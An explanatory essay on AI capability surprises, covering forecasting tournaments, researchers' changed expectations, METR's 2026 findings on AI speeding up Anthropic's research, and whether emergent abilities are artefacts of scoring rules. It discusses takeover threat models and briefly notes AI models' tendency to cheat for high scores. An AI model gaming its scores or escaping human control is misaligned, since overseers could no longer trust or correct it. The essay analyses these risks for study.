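# Capability surprises among AI researchers and what they imply for estimates of AI risk

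## What a capability surprise is and how it is said to bear on AI risk

A result about what an AI system can do is a capability surprise if some person or group had given it a low probability. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that in 2022 a panel of forecasters with good track records gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main world contest for school students, by 2025, while specialists gave it 8.6%. AI systems reached that level in July 2025.

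Researchers have reported similar surprises since at least 2020, when large language models turned out to be capable of few-shot learning, which means doing a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt, with no further training. Some people take this record as a reason to be less certain about where AI is going, and more worried. Others reply that many of the sudden gains come from the way researchers scored performance, or that a mistake about what systems can do is poor evidence about whether they will cause a catastrophe. Judging between these views requires knowing what counts as a surprise and which part of a risk estimate it should change.

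### Benchmarks and forecasters

Most claims about progress in AI rest on benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as several thousand competition mathematics problems marked right or wrong, and it allows researchers to compare systems built years apart. A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so close to the highest achievable score that it no longer separates them. It then cannot reveal further progress or further surprises. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that models were getting better at skills relevant to AI research while also becoming harder to measure.

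The best-known forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. The institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* describes two groups of participants. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions, typically those that resolve within about two years. Domain experts took part because of their professional knowledge of a subject such as AI, nuclear weapons or pandemics. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and concern about AI risk is common in that movement. A gap between the two groups' forecasts may therefore partly reflect who signed up rather than their expertise.

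### Three things called surprise

The word covers a forecast miss, a bend in a curve, and a feeling.

A forecast miss requires a recorded forecast with a named person or group, a probability, and a rule for deciding whether the event happened. It also depends on when the forecast was made, because a result that is a shock against one forecast can be close to an even bet in a later one. The Olympiad result was a miss for the superforecasters of 2022, but expectations had moved a long way before the contest. At one point before it, the community forecast on the site Metaculus for *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), which covered only open-source systems, had a median of April 2026 and put a quarter of the probability before February 2025. Shortly before the contest, Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?* noted that no system had yet scored at gold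 level, called the baseline high, and asked whether this could be the year.

A bend is a sharp upward turn in a curve of performance against time, model size or computing power, whether or not anyone made a forecast. The usual example is an emergent ability, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) defines, for few-shot tasks, as performance that stays at chance up to a certain scale and then rises well above it. Researchers dispute how many of these jumps remain when the scoring rule is changed.

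Another kind of surprise is the astonishment a researcher feels when they try a new model and can hardly believe the output. There is often no numerical record of this reaction, and people usually describe it afterward, when they may misremember what they had expected.

Any one of these can occur without the others. Suppose a benchmark score climbs by ten points every year, and a forecaster who expects a plateau gives a 5% chance to the next ten-point rise. If the score rises by ten points again, the forecaster has missed even though the trend has not changed. A miss can also occur without astonishing anyone. A person who gives a 10% chance to each of ten independent outcomes should expect about one of them to happen, and need not be astonished when it does. Astonishment may only mean that the astonished person had not been following the field.

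In November 2026, the same speed-up in AI progress surprised some observers and not others, because they had started from different forecasts. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the estimate was 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, did not find this surprising, but he was surprised that so many others did, including METR's own staff. He noted that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Outsiders cannot fully check the speed-up,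 because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Psychologists and neuroscientists also distinguish kinds of surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) compares 18 mathematical definitions and sorts them into four groups by what they measure. The first group measures the mismatch between a prediction and an observation, which is close to a forecast miss. The second measures the probability that the environment has changed, which is roughly what people infer from a bend. The third corrects for the observer's confidence, and the fourth measures how much the observation changes the observer's beliefs.

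A common measure of the mismatch between a forecast and an outcome is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. By that measure, the Olympiad result carried about 5.4 bits of surprise for the superforecasters and 3.5 for the experts. But an improbable result changes beliefs only if some rival view had made it more probable. A lottery draw carries far more bits of surprise, because any particular set of winning numbers is very improbable, yet nobody who sees the draw changes their mind about how lotteries work.

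### The disagreement over extinction

In the XPT, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined to include a fall in world population to below 5,000. The median AI expert gave about 3%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% and 6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute. Measured in percentage points, the two groups disagreed more about AI than about any other risk.

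Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed its views after four months of discussion in which participants had incentives to share their best arguments.

These medians are uncertain because answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. In a separate survey, members of the public gave a median extinction risk of 5% when the question used percentages and about 1 in 15 million when it used odds and different example probabilities. Superforecasters and experts handle probabilities more often and may be much less affected, but the tournament did not test this. Which group gave the higher median seems more reliable than the exact figures.

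Capability surprises are relevant because the superforecasters, who had the lower estimate of AI risk, had also given the lower probability to the Olympiad result. It takes several intermediate steps to get from this to the conclusion that they were too sceptical about AI in general and that their 0.38% estimate should rise.

### The argument from surprise

Set out in full, the argument runs:

1. New AI systems have repeatedly surprised the researchers and forecasters who study them.
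2. So the models of AI progress that these people rely on, whether written down or intuitive, are poor.
3. So they should widen their uncertainty about what future systems will be able to do.
4. Wider uncertainty puts more probability on dangerous capabilities arriving early or abruptly.
5. So estimates of the risk from AI should rise.

Parts of this argument are several years old. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), Ganguli and colleagues (2022) contrasted the general gains that researchers expect from larger models with the specific capabilities that surprise even the designers. *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models* (2026) reports that the same group argued a version of the fourth step: if abilities emerge unpredictably, dangerous ones might appear suddenly as developers scale their models up.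 The second step reappeared in the reaction to METR's findings about Anthropic, when thezvi wrote that anyone making a major update was probably right to do so but must have made a mistake in their earlier estimates.

### Four quantities a surprise might change

People who say that a capability surprise should raise risk estimates can mean several different things. The surprise might change the date when they expect AI to reach some dangerous level of capability, their uncertainty about that date, how abrupt they expect the gains before it to be, or the conditional risk, which is the probability of catastrophe if AI does reach that level.

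A forecaster can raise the chance that a capability arrives early by moving the central date forward or by widening the spread, and the early chance alone does not show which change was made. Suppose a forecaster's distribution for the arrival date is a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years. The chance of arrival before 2035 is then about 7%. If the forecaster doubles the standard deviation after a run of surprises and leaves the centre alone, that chance rises to about 23%. Moving the centre forward by seven and a half years, with the original spread, gives the same 23%. But the chance that the capability arrives later than 2065 is about 23% after the widening and only about 1% after the shift.

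The XPT groups already disagreed about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. Asked how likely the philosopher Nick Bostrom was to affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, superforecasters said 1% and experts said 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

Abruptness is how quickly the last stretch of progress toward a capability happens. Two forecasters can agree that the capability will arrive in 2040 but disagree about whether that last stretch will take ten years, with many weaker systems to learn from, or ten months. Much of the worry about sudden gains is about losing this warning time, so a change in abruptness can affect the risk even if the expected date stays the same.

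The risk by 2100 is roughly the probability that the capability arrives by then multiplied by the conditional risk, so a forecaster can be badly wrong about the first factor and right about the second. After the tournament, the organisers asked some participants to assume that AGI, defined as cheap AI that fully substitutes for human labour or an equally profound transformation, had arrived by 2070. On that assumption, the median forecast for human extinction by 2100 was 1% among superforecasters and 6% among experts. Without it, their medians for extinction from AI were 0.225% and 2%. The comparison is rough, since the conditional question did not specify AI as the cause and only about two dozen experts answered. Even so, a mistake about when AGI will arrive cannot explain the sixfold gap that remained when both groups assumed it had arrived.

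### Which evidence bears on which step

The first step is a claim about history, and testing it requires recorded forecasts. Case reports can show that particular researchers were astonished by a result, but not that they had thought it unlikely beforehand. A fair count also has to include forecasts that overestimated AI's capabilities. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than influential forecasts and extrapolated benchmark trends had implied. If he is right, AI has turned out less capable than people who trusted those projections expected, which is also a capability surprise.

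Scored forecasts also bear on the second step because they show whether errors were large and whether they were mostly in one direction. Researchers can test this step more directly by predicting an ability before anyone trains the model that would have it. Scaling experiments help explain why predictions fail. A jump in performance that disappears under a finer scoring rule suggests that the measure was poor, while one that persists is better evidence that forecasters had a poor model of progress.

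The third step, deciding how much to widen a distribution after a wrong forecast, is a question for probability theory and can't be settled by experiment. The answer depends on what the forecaster believed before and which rival views had predicted the result better.

Benchmark histories and scaling experiments are relevant to the fourth step. The histories show how quickly systems went from failure to near-perfect scores, and the experiments show whether abilities arrive in jumps. Forecasts made since 2024 also help show whether people who had already seen the earlier surprises still underestimated progress.

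The fifth step has the least support from these sources. Surveys can show whether people raised their risk estimates after a surprise, but not whether they were right to. Evidence on conditional risk would have to come from elsewhere and cover things that an Olympiad medal can't show, such as how well developers can control very capable systems or how governments would respond to them.

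## Case reports: researchers who say they were surprised

The evidence that AI progress surprises insiders is mostly testimony from researchers, who describe what they had expected, what a new system did, and how their view of the future changed. These accounts often include the reason for the expectation, which a bare forecast rarely does. But the views they changed may have little to do with catastrophe.

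### The reception of GPT-3 in 2020

In May 2020 OpenAI described GPT-3, a language model more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2. Both models had learned only to predict the next piece of a text. Researchers had reason to expect a larger model to predict better, because Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had shown earlier that year, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, that average prediction error falls smoothly as developers add computing power, data and parameters. That trend did not show which tasks a model with lower error could do. GPT-3 could translate, answer questions or do simple arithmetic after a few examples in the prompt, although its accuracy varied considerably between tasks.

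Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, wrote in *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that many people had expected diminishing returns from an increase in size like GPT-3's, but the gains had continued "to the surprise of most (including myself)". He called GPT-3 scary because OpenAI had used an old, simple design that was small by the standards of what a rich developer could build, and the curves still showed no sign of flattening. He had changed his mind about how far scaling would go, which would tend to bring forward the expected date of more capable systems. He didn't give a probability of catastrophe for before and after the change.

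The philosopher David Chalmers called GPT-3 "instantly one of the most interesting and important AI systems ever produced", while Sam Altman, who ran OpenAI, complained that the hype was "way too much". The people who built the model may have been the least surprised. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown et al., 2020) presented it as a test of a hypothesis they considered plausible, that few-shot learning would improve with scale. The result confirmed their guess but contradicted expectations outside the company. Without probabilities from either group, it's hard to say how large the surprise was.

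### Geoffrey Hinton in 2023

Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in spring 2023 so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the *New York Times* that he used to think machines smarter than people were "30 to 50 years or even longer away." A few days later he wrote on Twitter, "I now predict 5 to 20 years but without much confidence."

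Hinton's account of his old view seems accurate, because in 2015 he told the *New Yorker* that he expected such machines "no sooner than 2070", which was 47 years away when he left Google. He was also gloomy in 2015, and said he expected political systems to use the technology to terrorise people.

New systems were part of the reason for the change. Hinton cited PaLM, a Google language model that could explain why a joke was funny, and GPT-4, which seemed to know far more than any one person while having far fewer connections than a human brain. But he also gave a theoretical argument that didn't depend on any new benchmark result. Many copies of a digital model can learn from different data and then pool what they learn almost instantly, which brains can't do. He had spent decades assuming that making neural networks more like the brain would make them better, and he now suspected that their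 way of learning was already better than the brain's.

Hinton most clearly changed his timeline, from a range of 30 to 50 years to one of 5 to 20. The new range is narrower in years but proportionally wider, since its far end is four times its near end, compared with less than twice before. In December 2024 he told the BBC there was a 10 to 20% chance of AI causing human extinction within three decades. That is not a conditional risk, so it doesn't show whether the surprises of 2023 had changed his conditional estimate.

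### Andrej Karpathy between October and December 2025

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. He said that AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, "just don't work" well enough to do an employee's job, and that they had been little help when he wrote a recent piece of software.

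On 26 December he wrote, "I've never felt this much behind as a programmer." A month later he reported that in November he had done about 80% of his coding by hand, with some autocomplete, and left about 20% to agents. By December the proportions had reversed. He called this the biggest change to how he worked in about two decades of programming, and thought the agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence".

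This is a better record than the GPT-3 reactions because Karpathy had stated his earlier view in public, only about ten weeks before the later one. It is also narrow, because the October interview covered AGI, the economy and the state of agents, while the December post was about programming. In the post he gave no new date for AGI and no probability of disaster. He had already said in October that he expected people to lose control and understanding gradually as automation spread. The December post doesn't support citing him as a sceptic who changed his mind about AI risk. It shows that he had misjudged how soon one kind of tool would become useful, which might reasonably shorten his timeline.

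### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 is a better test, because several people had recorded their expectations before it appeared. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

METR explains in the report, which appears in German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that a marked acceleration would be surprising because research brings diminishing returns and progress depends on growth in computing power. Much faster progress would probably require a notable increase in some other input.

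The headline estimate is that Anthropic's benchmark index is rising 1.9 times as fast as before. A capability that was ten years away at the old pace would be a little over five years away if the new pace continued. At the ends of METR's 95% interval, 1.5 and 2.8 times, it would be about six and a half or three and a half years away. A forecaster could bring the date forward by that much without changing their opinion of how hard the capability is to build.

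METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the current acceleration. It guessed, with a lot of uncertainty, that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, and thought that other causes had played a large role in late 2025. Staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting human researchers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, staff estimated they were about twelve times as productive with the best internal model as they would have been without AI, double their estimate for a previous model a few months earlier. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR regarded those polls as very weak evidence because people had put little effort into their answers and a gain for one employee doesn't translate into an equal gain for the company.

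The 1.9 estimate could be too high or too low. It depends heavily on a few recent models, including three that finished training between July and October and that Anthropic had not released. Before METR added the newest models, the estimate was 1.7. thezvi concedes that, on public models alone, one could argue that there was a single jump at Claude Mythos, a model from the spring of 2026, and no lasting change of pace. METR also warned that Anthropic's progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would inflate any comparison with it, and that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check. But some growth rates had risen further in recent months, so the estimate could also be too low. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

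Anthropic's redactions to METR's full report, which ran to about 100 pages, leave outsiders little to narrow that range with. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help other developers go faster, but accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The redactions also hamper sceptics. Naam used little or no Anthropic data in his case against the benchmark trends because the company had not released comparable detail.

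METR's independence matters more than usual here because readers have to rely on its judgement. It takes no money from AI companies, though it depends on them for access. One co-author received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the project. METR has since changed its rules so that a person in that position would have to step aside.

### How the forecasters reacted

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon become too capable for humans to control. The group's main milestone is now the Superhuman AI Researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its automated ones.

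On 16 August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had barely changed and that better modelling had left them "somewhat more confident". But less than three months later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's findings to mean that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7, roughly the result of attributing 80% of the increase to AI. The group's most aggressive August forecast, from Daniel Kokotajlo's version of its model, had put the chance of a speed-up at least that large by November at less than 4%.

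On the −log₂ *p* measure, that is at least 4.6 bits of surprise, somewhat less than the superforecasters' surprise at the Olympiad result. The comparison makes the METR case look stronger than it is, though, because the gold-medal score is a matter of record, while the 1.7 is one group's interpretation of another group's uncertain estimate. If the true overall figure were 1.3, with the same share due to AI, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.24, which is within the range Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year.

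Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance that the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive before 2029, and Eli Lifland's median was about 2030. By 10 November, everyone who wrote the post expected it in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development, and named METR's report as the largest single influence on the change. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

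They reached 2027 by several routes:

- A straight-line extrapolation of the models' research taste, roughly the skill of choosing which ideas are worth pursuing, gave July or September 2027.
- Extrapolating how much staff said AI helped them gave mid-2028.
- Extending Anthropic's own figures on the automation of its research gave late 2027.
- The group also kept its existing model and discarded every simulated future that lacked a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026. In the futures that remained, the median was February 2027.

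The agreement among these results is limited evidence because they mostly rest on the same recent period at the same company. The February date has a further weakness. If a model assigned a probability under 4% to what happened, we may be in one of its faster futures, or the model may be wrong, in which case its remaining futures are a poor guide. Lifland and colleagues looked for the error and reached no firm conclusion.

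Lifland and Kokotajlo's response also differs from the third step of the argument from surprise, which recommends wider uncertainty. They mainly moved the date. As of November 2026, a median in 2027 puts half of the probability in a period of less than fourteen months. They may have kept a long tail of later dates, but the earlier half of their distributions became much more concentrated.

Their statements about danger changed along with their forecast dates. Kokotajlo wrote that he was "scared, sad, and angry". According to thezvi, Lifland feared that humanity might lose control of its future within three to twelve months. The post also argued that an early arrival would be worse than a late one because companies were not on track to make such a system reliably follow human intentions and would have less time to learn how. So the date can affect the conditional risk as well. But Kokotajlo's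 estimate was already very high without METR's findings. In 2024 he told the *New York Times* that he put the chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity at 70%.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. Based on METR's findings and Anthropic's safety policy, she thought the company had already passed the threshold that the policy calls dramatic acceleration. If AI development went through this feedback loop, she expected the resulting systems to be able to overpower human civilisation easily. According to Mother Jones, she also said the debate urgently needed "a far greater quantity and quality of concrete evidence".

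Paul Christiano's case is the most informative about conditional risk, because he had published comparable figures earlier. Christiano helped invent the standard method of training chatbots from human feedback and now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. In a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a 15% chance of AI capable of building a Dyson sphere, a structure that captures a star's energy, by 2030, and 40% by 2040. thezvi's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports that he now gave a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would arrive within a year if nobody slowed down. The milestones differ, but he very likely expected such powerful AI much sooner than he had in 2023.

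Christiano's conditional risk estimate may have moved much less. In the 2023 post *My views on "doom"*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%. In his November lectures, he put it at "something like a coin flip" if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Much of the difference could come from that condition, since the 2023 figure allowed for whatever precautions people would actually take. thezvi remarks that, apart from the timing, the world Christiano describes is close to the one he might have described in 2016. The lectures' case for expecting loss of control rests largely on how AI models behave, including their tendency to cheat for high scores, which is a different kind of evidence from a faster rise in capability.

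Researchers can sound far more alarmed than before if they come to expect such systems sooner, even if their view of how dangerous the systems would be hasn't changed. Suppose a researcher thinks a takeover is 50% likely once such systems exist. If they raise their estimate of the chance that the systems arrive within a year from 1 in 20 to 1 in 3, their estimate of the risk from systems built in that year rises from 2.5% to about 17%.

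METR's finding also bears, perhaps most directly, on how abruptly dangerous capabilities emerge. If progress per year has doubled, researchers have roughly half as long to study a weak version of a dangerous capability before a strong one appears.

### Whether anyone should have been surprised

Zvi Mowshowitz thought the evidence had already been public. Anthropic and OpenAI had been saying for months that their systems were speeding up their research, and on 18 November he asked why people had needed METR to investigate before they would believe it. He called the updates "directionally correct" but thought they should have come months earlier and that some people were now overreacting. He put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, lower than the estimates of the forecasters who had just changed their minds.

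A good deal of evidence supports him. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI research could accelerate substantially. In July, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, examined Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. He calculated that, on standard economic assumptions and if the code was of similar quality, coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of his colleagues disagreed. Overall progress may not rise as much as researchers' output, because experiments also need computing power, but the gain in output should have made a marked speed-up easier to believe. In September, Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February, as Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*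 reports. Later that month, in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, the company estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

But most of the explicit figures came after 16 August, when the AI Futures Project recorded its forecast. By early November, someone who had followed the news would have given METR's result a probability far above 4%. Part of the measured surprise therefore comes from the forecast's age.

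There were also sensible reasons to discount what the companies said. In a forum thread started by wunan, one commenter suspected that an AI company's self-reported speed-ups were inflated, and another didn't believe them. They could point to a 2025 METR experiment in which experienced software developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. Another reason for doubt was that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. But trusting the company's formal safety documents would have led to the opposite error. METR found that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

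Mowshowitz's complaint is harder to answer when it concerns a pattern of updates. In 2020, Cotra's median date for transformative AI was about 2050. In 2022 it was about 2040, and by late 2026 she was discussing superintelligence within a year. A calibrated person can't predict the direction of their next update, so someone who expects to shorten their timeline again should shorten it now. Kokotajlo's record is less regular. In November 2025 he said that progress was running somewhat behind *AI 2027* and gave "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though" as his expectation, but the next year progress was faster than he expected.

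### How much weight the testimony can bear

These cases do show that particular expectations failed, and in the better cases the reason is fairly clear. Hinton had assumed that brains learn in a better way than neural networks do. METR's staff had expected diminishing returns and dependence on computing power to limit the pace of progress. The cases are useful to anyone who still holds one of those assumptions.

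Case reports can't show how often researchers' predictions fail, because nobody has counted the colleagues who were not surprised. If 2,000 perfectly calibrated researchers each make one prediction with 95% confidence, about 100 of them will be wrong. That is enough to supply many articles about surprised experts, even when the field's forecasts are sound. Journalists and podcasters have little reason to interview the other 1,900.

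The November 2026 reactions of Lifland, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Christiano are also closer to one surprise than four, because they were largely responding to the same events, centred on METR's report. The four belong to a small circle. Cotra and Christiano are married, and Mother Jones notes that the organisations that dominate AI safety are mainly those that fear existential risk. Their alarm shows how people who already expected danger responded to evidence that it was closer. The magazine adds that some former sceptics had partly changed their position, which would be more informative if anyone had recorded who they were and what they believed before. It also reports that OpenAI, using a similar measure, found only a small increase in its own pace.

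Faulty memory is a problem especially for the older cases, and it can exaggerate or understate surprise. One person may recall more confidence than they had because it makes a better story, and another may sincerely but wrongly believe that they saw the result coming. Mowshowitz's statement that the finding did not surprise him and Branwen's statement that GPT-3 did surprise him both need to be checked against dated forecasts.

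Even people who follow the subject closely still disagreed after the report. According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, the AI researcher and forecaster Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. Both agreed, however, that the gap between their probabilities was not huge and that even the lower one was high enough for society to need a plan.

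## Scaling experiments: sudden gains and the choice of metric

Researchers may keep misjudging new models because some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, with no sign of them in smaller models' scores. Wei, Tay and colleagues made the best-known statement of this claim in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models", and argued that nobody could predict such abilities simply by extrapolating from the smaller models.

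If the reports of sudden gains were right, they would support two steps of the argument from surprise: that researchers' models of AI progress are poor, and that dangerous capabilities may arrive abruptly. Much of the dispute is about how researchers scored the models' answers.

### How scaling experiments work

In a scaling experiment, researchers train several models of the same design on similar data, each larger than the last, and give them all the same test. They then plot each model's score against the computation used to train it, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. Larger models usually get more computation, so a plot against the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, tends to have the same shape. The compute axis is normally logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies the compute by ten. A line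 that looks almost vertical can therefore cover a severalfold increase in compute.

GPT-3's arithmetic is the classic example. Brown and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested eight sizes of the model, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on ten kinds of problem. Each model attempted 2,000 problems of each kind after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt, and an answer counted only if every digit was right. On most kinds of problem, there was a large gap between the two largest models:

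| Problem | 13 billion parameters | 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition | about 50% | 100% |
| Two-digit subtraction | about 50% | 98.9% |
| Three-digit addition | under 10% | 80.2% |
| Three-digit subtraction | under 10% | 94.2% |
| Two-digit multiplication | under 10% | 29.2% |
| Four-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 25–26% |
| Calculations with three one-digit numbers | under 10% | 21.3% |
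| Five-digit addition and subtraction | under 10% | 9–10% |

The largest model had probably not memorised the answers. When Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the three-digit problems, they found only 17 of the 2,000 additions and 2 of the 2,000 subtractions. Many of the wrong answers came from failing to carry a one, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation.

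The same models' scores followed quite different curves on other tests. They rose smoothly with size on most word-unscrambling puzzles, but none of the models could reverse the letters of a word.

The arithmetic results also leave a large gap in training compute between the two largest GPT-3 models. According to figures that Wei and colleagues compiled, the largest used nearly fourteen times as much as the second largest, so the results don't show whether scores rose steadily across that gap or jumped somewhere inside it.

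### Where the curves turned upward

Wei and colleagues gathered dozens of earlier results in which models did little or no better than chance up to some scale and then did much better. Several of their examples came from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks contributed by many researchers. On a BIG-Bench test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3's score began to rise at about 2 × 10²² FLOPs. The score of LaMDA, a family of Google language models, didn't begin to rise until about 10²³ FLOPs, five times as much compute.

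MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, including history, law and mathematics, with four options per question, so guessing gives 25%. Models from the GPT-3 family and two DeepMind families, Gopher and Chinchilla, scored no better than guessing when trained with about 10²² FLOPs or less, but far better with 3 to 5 × 10²³. Here too, the experiment included few models in the range where scores rose. The largest Gopher model used about 43 times as much compute as the next largest, and the largest Chinchilla model used about 66 times as much.

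The Word in Context test asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and Chinchilla did no better than chance on it, even at their largest sizes (about 3 × 10²³ and 6 × 10²³ training FLOPs). Brown and colleagues, who developed GPT-3, suspected that it failed because it reads text in only one direction, and they suggested building a model of similar size that reads in both. Wei and colleagues report that Google's PaLM later beat chance at 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOPs without that change, so GPT-3's developers had suggested the wrong reason for its failure.

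The amount of compute at which an ability appears can also differ between models. A 62-billion-parameter version of PaLM beat chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks where LaMDA and GPT-3 models that were larger and used more training compute had done little better than guess. Wei and colleagues thought better training data and changes in design might explain this, but nobody had run the expensive experiments needed to separate the causes.

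The researchers also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand and found no clear pattern in which types showed sudden gains. Such gains were fairly uncommon among arithmetic and mathematics tasks, although some of the earliest examples had come from arithmetic. The sorting required judgement about what counted as nearly random performance. Two of the co-authors worked together and kept only the cases on which they confidently agreed.

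### How a scoring rule can produce a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) proposed in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that these jumps come mainly from the metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. They started from Kaplan and colleagues' finding that prediction error, called the loss, falls smoothly as models grow. The loss is an average over tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a single token it equals −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token. So *p* = exp(−loss), and a smooth fall in loss means a smooth rise in *p*.

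Now suppose that the correct answer is *L* tokens long and the researcher gives credit only if all of them are right. If the model gets each token right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that the whole answer is right is *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*ᴸ. For an answer of ten tokens, this gives:

| Chance that each token is right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that the whole answer is right |
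|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising *p* from 0.50 to 0.80 adds only 11 points to the score for whole answers, while raising it from 0.90 to 0.99 adds 55. A researcher who counted wrong tokens would therefore see steady progress, but one who marked whole answers would see the model go from almost always failing to nearly always succeeding within a few steps.

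A small test makes the start of the curve look even flatter. If a model's true success rate is 0.1%, it has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 questions, the same score as a model with no ability at all.

The formula alone doesn't produce a sudden jump, though. The score for whole answers is exp(−*L* × loss), so halving the loss changes the score to its square root. Starting from 0.1%, four successive halvings give 3%, 18%, 42% and 65%. If each halving required a model ten times larger, the climb from 3% to 65% would take a thousandfold increase in size and would look like a long slope on a plot with many models. Schaeffer and colleagues name three causes of an apparent jump: a harsh metric, too few test questions to detect low success rates, and too few large models. The wide gaps between model sizes in the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla families fit the third cause well.

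Multiple-choice tests need a slightly different explanation, because the answer is usually a single letter, so *L* is 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives a general version, in which a model's underlying score rises gradually with scale but the benchmark records only how often that score passes a threshold. For a multiple-choice question, the threshold is the point where the model rates the correct option above every wrong one.

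The more similar the questions are, the more abrupt the result looks. Suppose the underlying scores on the questions follow a bell curve whose average rises by one unit with every tenfold increase in compute. If the standard deviation is one unit, the share of questions above the threshold might go from 2% to 16%, then 50%, then 84%. If the standard deviation is a quarter of a unit, the same underlying progress takes the share from practically zero to 50% in one tenfold increase and to practically 100% in the next.

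### Three tests of the explanation

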